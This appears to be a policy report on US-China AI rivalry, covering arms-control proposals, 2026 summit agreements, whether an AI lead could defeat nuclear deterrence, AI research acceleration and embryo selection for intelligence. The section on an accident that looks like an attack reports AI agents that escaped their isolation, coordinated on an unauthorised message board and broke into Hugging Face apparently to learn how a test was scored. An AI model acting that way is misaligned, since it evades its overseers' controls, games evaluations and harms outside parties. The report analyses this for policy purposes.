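But parts of the strategy conflict. A hidden data centre is harder to attack but also harder to monitor, so a country that conceals its AI programme leaves its rival with the poor information that Mazarr wants to avoid. Spare capacity and better cybersecurity would give some of the same protection without hiding anything. The third part has a different problem. Two countries that are each determined not to fall behind are in a race, so Mazarr's strategy does more for crisis stability than for arms-race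 stability.

His forecast is also uncertain. He accepts that leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as the facts, and that a single clear threshold could change how both governments behave. Amodei has since described a drastic acceleration in AI progress. Faster progress could still come in many small, uneven steps, but it leaves less time to build trust or strengthen defences. Better cybersecurity and spare generators might achieve very little against a rival's superintelligence.

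### Three ways to prevent an attack, and a cartel

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) proposed several related measures. RAND and Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned its papers.

In a paper that appears alongside Fearon's, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI programmes into three groups. A state can threaten to retaliate, protect its programme so that an attack would probably fail, or make peace more attractive through openness or shared technology. Threatening retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also warns that leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. An AI-assisted strike that could disarm a nuclear power may be a fantasy, but a government that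 thought its rival would soon be capable of one might still attack first.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, but civilian and military AI often do the same things and may be part of the same systems. To check a limit on military AI, inspectors would need to see a country's military and commercial secrets, which few governments would allow.

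Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on standards that made military systems recognisable, such as special hardware, digital watermarks that others could check, or particular safety procedures. They would not limit how capable AI could become. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products and help cover compliance costs, while companies that stayed out could lose access to profitable markets.

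Such labels could prevent some dangerous misunderstandings. If a Chinese official could tell that an American system managed hospital supplies rather than chose missile targets, China would have less reason to fear it. The labels would work only if members could not secretly use civilian AI for military purposes, but a general-purpose model can switch from civilian to military work with new instructions.

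The cartel would also miss much of the danger from superintelligence. The leading American projects belong to companies, so their research would probably count as civilian. Beijing might accept that a data centre labelled civilian was not guiding missiles, but it would still not know whether the AI inside was close to starting an intelligence explosion.

Two other contributors disagree about the speed of AI development. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before human-level AI, when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage argues that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security, and he wants common standards with ways to check that they are followed. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which is hard to maintain when each side fears helping the other catch up.

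### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have taken a few steps of the kind Mazarr recommends. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed after the Beijing summit in May that Trump and Xi had agreed to start official talks on AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says one of the summit's less noticed achievements was to start work on new institutions to handle the two countries' vulnerabilities to each other.

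The summit also set up a Board of Trade, whose remit appears to exclude AI, advanced chips and military technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* calls the new boards "a management device" rather than a strategic settlement.

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to machines far more capable than people.

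China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The article reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some analysts thought the working groups and crisis channels might steady relations.

Both governments expected the next round of AI talks by the end of November. On 10 November, Bessent said the summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them.

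Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent listed their agreement on human involvement in military decisions among the trip's main achievements. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's report of his account includes no mention of a separate session of officials or an exchange of testing methods.

The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But it is vague, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. If an officer has thirty seconds to approve a list of 200 targets chosen by AI, a human is involved but has little control.

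The competition continued. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in foreign data centres. Trump opposed global regulation of the technology in his speech to the other leaders in Shenzhen, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026). Bessent saw no contradiction because, he said, the rule on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

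### An accident that looks like an attack

An event in July 2026 shows why an incident channel might be useful. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

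Both companies were American, so there was no international crisis. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from a leading American laboratory. Under MAIM, governments should expect cyberattacks on their AI projects as an early form of sabotage, so Chinese leaders might have thought a deliberate campaign had begun. METR published its findings the month after the break-in, but a government might have had only hours to decide how to respond.

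American officials could have used the channel to warn China that the agents were out of control, explain how to block them and report when OpenAI had shut them down. But OpenAI would first have had to notice the problem and tell the American government.

China would also have had to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered an attack might also claim it was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and an attack equally likely, and assume that an innocent government would always call to explain, while a guilty one would call with the same story 80 per cent of the time. The call then lowers the chance of a deliberate attack only from 50 to 44 per cent. If the caller also provides records that an innocent government could always produce, but a guilty one could fake only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 7 per cent.

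The channel will therefore be much more useful if the two governments decide beforehand what evidence to exchange. Berkowitz points out that when they announced the channel, they had not made clear which incidents it would cover or what each side would tell the other.

### Reassurance about human enhancement

An incident channel would be of little use for embryo selection or heritable genome editing, because a failed trial does not look like an attack on another country. Sharing technology, one of Mueller's inducements, is more promising, because it would address Benson-Tilsen's worry that a country falling behind in enhancement might rush its AI programme.

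The cartel's labels would work poorly for enhancement because the same technology can have both civilian and military uses. The same pill can keep a nurse or a fighter pilot awake, and an interface developed for a paralysed patient might later let a soldier control drones.

### Can small agreements lead to larger ones?

None of the 2026 agreements limits the training of more capable AI or lets inspectors into a data centre. A company in either country could start building a superintelligence without breaking any of them. Supporters of binding limits can fairly object that better communication does not make accidents less likely, though it makes them less likely to cause a war.

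Supporters of limited restraint reply that arms control has often begun with modest steps. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the partial test ban that August. In September 1971 they promised to warn each other about nuclear accidents, and in May 1972 they signed their first limits on long-range missiles.

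This history shows that small agreements can come before larger ones, but it is weaker evidence that the small ones cause the larger ones. Test-ban talks began in 1958 and the missile talks in 1969, so governments were already negotiating the larger agreements when they signed the smaller ones. The United States and China have announced no comparable negotiations on limiting AI development. After their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, the two countries cooperated little further on AI until the talks of May 2026.

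Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A realistic next step would be to agree on a list of AI incidents that require a warning, since neither country would have to slow its research or admit inspectors.

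## Could a lead in AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Small agreements like these can keep the peace only if the state that is behind in AI can tolerate its rival's lead. The arguments for racing and for sabotage both depend on the premise that it might not, because AI could bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to disarm or dominate its rivals despite their nuclear weapons.

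To disarm a nuclear power, the state leading in AI would have to stop almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons from reaching their targets. It could find and destroy submarines and mobile missiles, cut the links that carry the order to fire, and shoot down whatever the rival still launched. It would not need to do all of these perfectly. With a flawless missile shield, for example, it could leave the submarines alone.

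### How many warheads would get through?

Suppose the rival has 200 deliverable warheads. China's stockpile is larger, though not every warhead is ready to fire. If a first strike destroys 90 per cent of the 200, 20 remain. If defences then stop 90 per cent of those, two still arrive, and the attacker may lose two cities despite having stopped 99 per cent of the arsenal.

| Share of 200 warheads stopped | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
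|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 20 | Almost zero |
| 99 per cent | 2 | 13 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.2 | 82 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.02 | 98 per cent |

Under the Cold War formula for a first strike, the 13 per cent chance of complete success in the second row justifies attacking only if the prize is worth more than about 6.5 times what the attacker would lose to retaliation. This assumes that the strike itself brings the attacker no other losses.

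The last column assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently, but in practice they travel together. Suppose that the 200 warheads are on ten submarines, 20 to a boat, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of sinking each boat. The average number that survive is still two, but there is a 90 per cent chance that none survives and a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least 20 do. Even this may overstate the defender's chances, because a tracking method that works on one submarine would probably work on all of them. Nuclear powers therefore have a good reason to keep several kinds of weapon.

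### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Radio waves and light do not travel far in seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. AI could pick out the faint sound of an engine from background noise, decide where to search and combine reports from many sensors. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) gives the example of sensors laid across the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which could send an alert when a submarine passed.

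He doubts that this would make submarines easy to find. An underwater drone has to be quiet and stay out for a long time, but it is small, carries little power and cannot easily report what it hears. British and Chinese submarines have to leave through known passages, but watching even those would take a very large number of sensors, with better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. The rival could also keep its submarines in defended home waters or send out decoys that sound like them. A navy could test the idea by trying to follow all its own submarines for a month using only its sensors. An attacker would have to know where every submarine is at the same moment, so detecting one now and then would not be enough.

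Mobile missiles on land are easier to see. Drones could watch the launch trucks for long periods, and AI could combine pictures and signals fast enough to track the trucks almost in real time. Horowitz answers that the attacker must also pass a truck's location to its weapons and get them there before the truck moves.

If a mobile missile launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour and an attack takes 30 minutes, the launcher could end up anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it started. A warhead that destroys launchers within 3 kilometres covers only a hundredth of that area. If the attack takes five minutes, the warhead covers more than a third of the area the launcher could reach. AI can shorten the analysis but not the attacking missile's flight time. It might steer the missile towards a moving launcher, but only with an unbroken view of it, which the crew can block by using tunnels,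 camouflage or jamming, or by shooting down drones. The relevant test is an exercise in which searchers have to follow every launcher at once while the opposing force tries to hide them.

### Disabling command systems and intercepting missiles

AI that is good at finding software flaws might help an attacker break into the networks that carry launch orders. But the attacker cannot rehearse on the real network, and a flaw that worked last month may no longer be there. Nuclear powers also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the government has been destroyed. Horowitz describes a Soviet system called Perimeter. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully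 deployed it.

A cyberattack that only delayed a launch order would leave the missiles intact, and the rival could fire them once it restored contact. A government can learn something about its own weakness by having AI agents attack a copy of its command network. Rivals would not see the results, so the vulnerability of command networks to cyberattack may be the last part of the question to be settled.

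Better software might help most with interception. In space, with no air resistance, a light balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Suppose 20 surviving missiles each release one warhead and nine decoys. A defender that could not tell them apart would need 400 interceptors to fire two at each object. If AI could identify every warhead correctly, the defender would need only 40. If each interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of hitting, one warhead in 25 would still get through on average, and the defender would have about a 44 per cent chance of stopping all 20.

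The rival can redesign its decoys, add warheads or deliver them by another route. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that may or may not be close to deployment, would avoid missile defences. Tests of the defences would be convincing only if the defenders did not know beforehand what the decoys looked like. The defenders would also have to manufacture the interceptors, and rivals could probably see that happening years before they were ready.

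Horowitz writes about AI built for particular tasks and sets human-level AI aside. He accepts that if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume, the danger to second-strike forces will be greater. An intelligence explosion might produce the missing batteries and sensors as well as better algorithms. So his objections are strong against today's AI and much weaker against a superintelligence with years to build things. The leading state would still have to manufacture and deploy the equipment while its rival responded. For example, a rival that doubled its arsenal to 400 warheads would get four through a defence that stopped 99 per cent of them.

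The state leading in AI might also try to dominate its rivals without disarming them. It could outgrow them economically, take over their export markets or break into their civilian computer systems. Nuclear threats are not very credible against a competitor that is merely getting richer. But a rival with a working arsenal could still deter invasion, and probably any demand that it surrender. The leader's victory would then be much less complete than supporters of racing hope and supporters of sabotage fear.

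### Why fear alone could be dangerous

Horowitz's main argument is that states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. AI can give a nuclear force more speed and endurance, but makes it somewhat less reliable. A state that is sure its weapons would survive has little reason to accept this tradeoff, because it can take its time to confirm an attack. A state that expects to lose its weapons may hand early warning over to machines, launch as soon as an attack appears on its screens, or let local commanders fire without further orders.

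The pattern fits the limited evidence. While the United States was developing the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its bombers and land-based missiles said he liked having "the man in the loop". Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, has been more interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation.

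He stresses that beliefs about a technology matter, as well as what it can do. A mistaken fear could therefore be as destabilising as a justified one. If Pakistan wrongly concluded that India could track its launchers, it might adopt a faster, less careful way of firing them.

The main danger is false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. Suppose a system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. If officers catch 95 per cent of them, we should expect a mistaken launch about once in 200 years, but if they trust the machine and catch only half, we should expect one about every 20 years.

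People tend to trust machines too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it. He expects this problem to be worst early, when enthusiasm for a technology exceeds its performance. Later, militaries may trust it too little, but with experience their trust should come to match its performance.

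There are good objections, some of which he raises himself. Armed forces want to control their most destructive weapons, and America, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Faster detection could give leaders more time to think. Uncrewed submarines or aircraft that stayed out for months might also make a small arsenal harder to destroy, and so restore its owner's confidence that it would survive an attack.

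Seeing which states automate first would help show whether insecurity drives the choice, but Horowitz suggests that autocrats may also prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers. North Korea is both autocratic and insecure, so its choices could not show which of the two led it to automate. A better test would be whether the same government took more risks after it lost confidence in its weapons, or fewer after it built safer ones. Horowitz's argument also implies that the states that most need agreements to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, such as the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, will find them least appealing.

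### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Whether a lead could grow large enough to overcome these obstacles depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score.

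According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

A speed-up in this range would turn a six-month lead into about eight to 18 months of progress at the old pace, compared with ten years for a twentyfold speed-up. Chinese companies can also use AI in their research, which would keep the gap smaller.

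Anthropic's figure may be too high. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. The tests also consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, unlike most research. And AI was probably not the only cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models were an advance in method, which rivals can adopt.

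The most worried people expect the effect to compound. In the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra warns that a "naive extrapolation" would mean superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed of research. At twice the old speed, the first two years' worth takes a year. The next takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the whole remaining series adds up to one more year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although he allows that one may appear. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,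 in which AI improves its successors.)

People still do essential parts of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also gives an early answer of no.

Even very fast AI speeds up only the steps it can do. If coding took 40 per cent of a project's time and AI made it ten times as fast, the whole project would run only about 1.6 times as fast. The project could run twenty times as fast only if the steps that AI does not speed up took no more than 5 per cent of the original time.

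This may explain Google's conflicting statements. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI was automating parts of it. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported at the end of November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google's AI laboratory, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. AI may have helped with design and debugging without shortening the whole process much, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a commercial success, which may have made him less careful about its causes. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), but a new release does not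 necessarily mean a large advance in capability.

Google caught up with one of the leaders despite reporting no significant speed-up. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model outside its lighter Flash range. A Chinese company might not manage the same, because Google has far more money and computing power than most rivals.

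The compounding forecast is easy to test in principle. If it is right, the pace should double again by about the middle of 2027. If Anthropic is still moving at twice the old rate then, the simple extrapolation was wrong. The pace will be difficult to measure, because models do so well on existing tests that further gains barely show. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

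Governments should not rely on companies to announce the change promptly. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. In early November the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

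### How far behind is China?

The best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are Chinese. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best of these performs about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. That gap is close to the lead of three to six months that April's article about Bessent mentioned.

Comparing models on cybersecurity is useful because an attacker would need that skill to disable a command system, but it is only one skill. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. American laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Chinese laboratories may too. An intelligence agency would need to compare the best internal models on both sides, using the same tests and similar amounts of compute.

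If American research now runs twice as fast as before, a lead of six and a half months equals 13 months of progress at the old pace. But having better models for a year does not give the United States a network of ocean sensors or several hundred interceptors. On present evidence, the American lead is far too small to disarm China.

### What spreads a lead and what preserves it

A rival can close the gap by stealing a model's files, reading published research or studying models that anyone can download. It can also ask the leader's model many questions and train its own model on the answers. Outsiders cannot easily judge which of these matters most. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. If better methods explain much of it, part of the lead consists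 of ideas, which a rival can obtain more easily than a data centre.

Anthropic evidently thinks other developers could copy its methods. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy may therefore preserve a lead for a while, but it also stops rivals and the public from judging how large the lead is.

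Withholding a model prevents competitors from training on its answers. When Google launched Argon at the end of September, it gave access only to selected users. But a company that withholds its best model gives up sales. 商傳媒 reported that after Google released a later model, Neon, spending on Google's models through the marketplace OpenRouter overtook spending on OpenAI's. Competition at home pushes American companies to release models that a government concerned only with China might prefer them to withhold.

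Chips are harder to copy than ideas, but some are smuggled. A news item displayed beside 商傳媒's article said that servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips were suspected of reaching Shanghai. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, said it had legally shipped them as samples to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 and was tracing them. Thousands of such machines would alter the balance of computing power, but a few samples would do little more than help engineers study the hardware. Power use and satellite pictures of data centres could help show whether smuggling had reached that scale, although they would not reveal chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

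The most useful measure of how fast new AI abilities spread would be the time between an ability first appearing inside an American company and a Chinese model matching it. The public usually sees only release dates, so companies would have to tell governments in confidence when each ability first appeared. If the gap stays near six months while research accelerates, China is keeping pace in calendar time. A gap of several years might give the leader time to turn better research into sensors and interceptors.

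## How much could human enhancement shift power between states?

With the methods available in 2026, human enhancement would barely change the balance between states. Choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by three to seven points on average, and the first such children would begin research careers in the 2050s. A method that added 30 points could matter a great deal, but no such method exists yet.

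IQ scores in the population average 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. About two people in three score between 85 and 115, and about one in 740 scores above 145.

### What embryo selection adds

The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the best predicted IQ is

spread among siblings × accuracy of the prediction × expected maximum of n draws.

Children of the same parents inherit different mixtures of their parents' genes, and these differences give siblings' IQs a standard deviation of roughly 7.5 points. Accuracy here means the correlation between the predicted and the real genetic differences, from 0 for a useless prediction to 1 for a perfect one. It has to hold within families, because parents choose only among their own embryos. The last term is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, counted in standard deviations. It is 1.16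 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. With an accuracy of 0.3, ten embryos give

7.5 × 0.3 × 1.54 ≈ 3.5 IQ points.

| Accuracy | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6 points | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.5 | 4.4 points | 5.8 points | 9.4 points |
| 1 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Doubling the accuracy doubles the gain, while going from ten embryos to 100 raises it by only about 60 per cent.

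The best-known estimate is much higher than 3.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 analysis, reports their estimate for ten embryos as 11.5 points. They used the same spread of 7.5, so their figure assumes perfect prediction. Even so, in the abstract of *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), they expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

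### How accurate are the predictions?

Clinics make these predictions with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested one such score on simulated embryos, which they created by combining the genomes of real people. The score explained about 4 per cent of the variation in IQ, and the highest-scoring of ten embryos came out about 3 IQ points above the average. With five embryos, the typical yield of one cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the gain was about 2.5 points.

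Polygenic scores have improved since then. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) combined a score for intelligence with one for years of schooling. The combined score explained 12 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among young British adults. If it worked equally well between siblings, selecting the best of ten embryos would yield a gain of 5 to 6 points.

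The score probably works less well among siblings, because Lin and Plomin tested it on unrelated people, and scores for schooling do much worse within families. In *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction*, a 2020 study, the correlation between predicted and actual differences in schooling was 0.256 for unrelated pairs but only 0.089 for siblings. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a guide to the Karavani study, explains that a score can succeed partly by picking up a person's ancestry or the kind of home their parents provided. Siblings share both, so this part of the score does not help in choosing between them.

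Sources also disagree about how good the scores could ever become. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, estimates that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 6 points, however much data geneticists collect on common variants. It adds that one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis with figures from 2016 and 2017, put the limit at 9 points. The lower figure is the better guide to choosing embryos because it comes from comparing siblings. However, noise in short IQ tests makes a genetic score look less accurate than it is. Correcting for this could raise the limit by a point or two, and data on rare variants might raise it further.

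Companies already sell such predictions. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, the American company Nucleus Genomics offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits including intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the best and the worst, the gain over an average embryo would be about half that, or 7 points. That would require an accuracy of about 0.6, and scientific critics question whether the predictions are that accurate.

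Nobody can yet check any of these figures against grown children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, does not recommend routinely using such screening alone to choose embryos, partly because researchers have not fully tested the scores in embryos.

The real gain is also smaller because some embryos fail. If the best one does not survive freezing and the second does not implant, the parents must use the third. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses in two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, the gain fell from about 3 points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. A state programme could do better by recruiting young women, who produce more usable eggs than typical IVF patients.

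Results for individual children would vary widely. Karavani and colleagues considered a case in which the score explained 15 per cent of the variation in IQ, much more than theirs did, and the prediction also made full use of the parents' IQs. A child chosen from ten embryos would then have an expected IQ of about 106, but about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 100. This uncertainty matters more to parents than to a government, because individual differences would largely average out in a programme with thousands of children.

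Carmi Lab mentions two further problems that a government would have to take more seriously. The scores work considerably worse in populations without European ancestry, so China could not rely on Western scores and would need large studies of its own people. Genes associated with higher IQ are also associated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism, so a national programme might raise the rates of both.

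### From one child to a generation

Suppose a country has a million births a year. If IQ follows a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 1,350 of those children will have an IQ above 145. The table shows how that number would change if some children gained IQ points.

| Average gain per child | 2 per cent of births | 10 per cent of births |
|---|---|---|
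| 3.5 points | 1,380 | 1,500 |
| 7 points | 1,440 | 1,780 |
| 11.5 points | 1,580 | 2,490 |
| 30 points | 4,500 | 17,100 |

In the first row, 20,000 children gain 3.5 points each. Selection raises the number of them who score above 145 from 27 to about 57, which increases the national total of 1,350 by about 2 per cent. If the same children gained 30 points each, nearly 3,200 of them would score above 145, and the national total would more than triple.

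These figures assume that the selected children would otherwise have been average, but the first users are more likely to be wealthy and well educated. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families already buy a possible genetic advantage that others cannot. If the 20,000 children would have averaged 110 anyway, with the same spread, a gain of 3.5 points would add about 160 people above 145 instead of 30, which is still only about 12 per cent of the national total.

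Demand may not be the main limit on how many people are enhanced. Dolan (2026), *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, describes a study in which 61 per cent of people said they would be willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But answering a survey is much easier than going through IVF, which is expensive, uncomfortable and somewhat risky for the woman. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, it is doubtful that more than about 10 per cent of Americans would ever use embryo selection.

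The gain would also reach the workforce slowly. Children born in 2028 will turn 25 in 2053. If research careers last 40 years, selected generations would make up only about a quarter of the workforce by 2063. By then, a 2 per cent rise in each generation would have increased the number of researchers above 145 by about 0.5 per cent. By comparison, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving at nearly twice their earlier pace in October 2026.

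### What would a higher IQ be worth to a state?

Shulman and Bostrom call human capital (people's skills and knowledge) a major input to scientific progress. If most important discoveries come from a few exceptional people, a small rise in average intelligence could have a large effect, because the number of people at the top would grow by a much larger percentage. In the example above, a gain of 3.5 points doubled the number of selected children who scored above 145.

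The opposing argument is that countries often already have enough talent. The Soviet Union had some of the best mathematicians and physicists in the world but fell behind in computers and most consumer industries. Thirty more gifted people are of little use to a country that cannot give them laboratories, funding and freedom to disagree with their superiors, and they may emigrate. A government could also admit 30 exceptional scientists from abroad next year at almost no cost, possibly depriving a rival of them.

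Economists disagree about how much an IQ point is worth to the person who has it. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated that embryo selection would lose an American family $358 on average under the lowest estimate of this value and gain them $6,230 under the highest, in 2016 dollars. An estimate of how much a point adds to a country's military power would be far less certain, because it would also depend on how the government used its scientists.

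The dispute hardly matters for gains of a few points, because even on the most optimistic view of IQ, 30 people per million births would not threaten another state's nuclear weapons. It matters much more for gains of 30 points.

### Could any method add 30 points?

The most plausible candidate is iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in its current form in 2009. It would repeat selection over several generations in a laboratory without waiting for anyone to grow up:

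1. Technicians choose the embryos with the best predicted traits.
2. They extract stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine these to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the process until the gains are large enough.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that maturing the eggs and sperm might take six months or less. If each cycle took six months and added 3.5 points, nine cycles would add more than 30 points in four and a half years. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the process uses up genetic variation and the scores may stop working for embryos unlike anyone in the original data.

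According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Success in mice does not show that the method would be safe in people, and a fault in the process could affect every embryo descended from the same cells. A guess in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the technique more than ten years away, and possibly decades.

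For a government, the most important feature of this method is that the high cost would come at the start. One set of embryos could supply many families, so the cost per child might become quite low. The parents would have to accept a child less closely related to them than usual, or not related at all. Few might volunteer, and a government that wanted thousands of such children might be tempted to pressure people to take part.

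Heritable genome editing could in theory produce equally large gains. *Embryo Editing* (2016) points out that if every embryo receives the same edits, little is lost when one fails to implant, which is an advantage over selection. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and Lin and Plomin note that even the strongest common ones each explain less than 0.05 per cent of the variation. For a variant carried by half of all chromosomes in the population, that means less than half an IQ point for each copy changed. Adding 30 points would therefore take more than 60 edits to the strongest variants, and probably hundreds to typical ones. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, 60 edits would carry a 45 per cent chance of at least one such error.

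Geneticists would also need to know which variants cause higher intelligence. A score can make good predictions from a variant that tends to be inherited along with the real cause, but editing that variant would not raise intelligence.

Companies in 2026 are attempting much simpler edits. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes a visit to Origin Genomics, a New York company testing ways to repair single disease-causing genes. If the company succeeds, it will make later work on intelligence easier, but that work would still require hundreds of changes, each with an effect too small to notice on its own.

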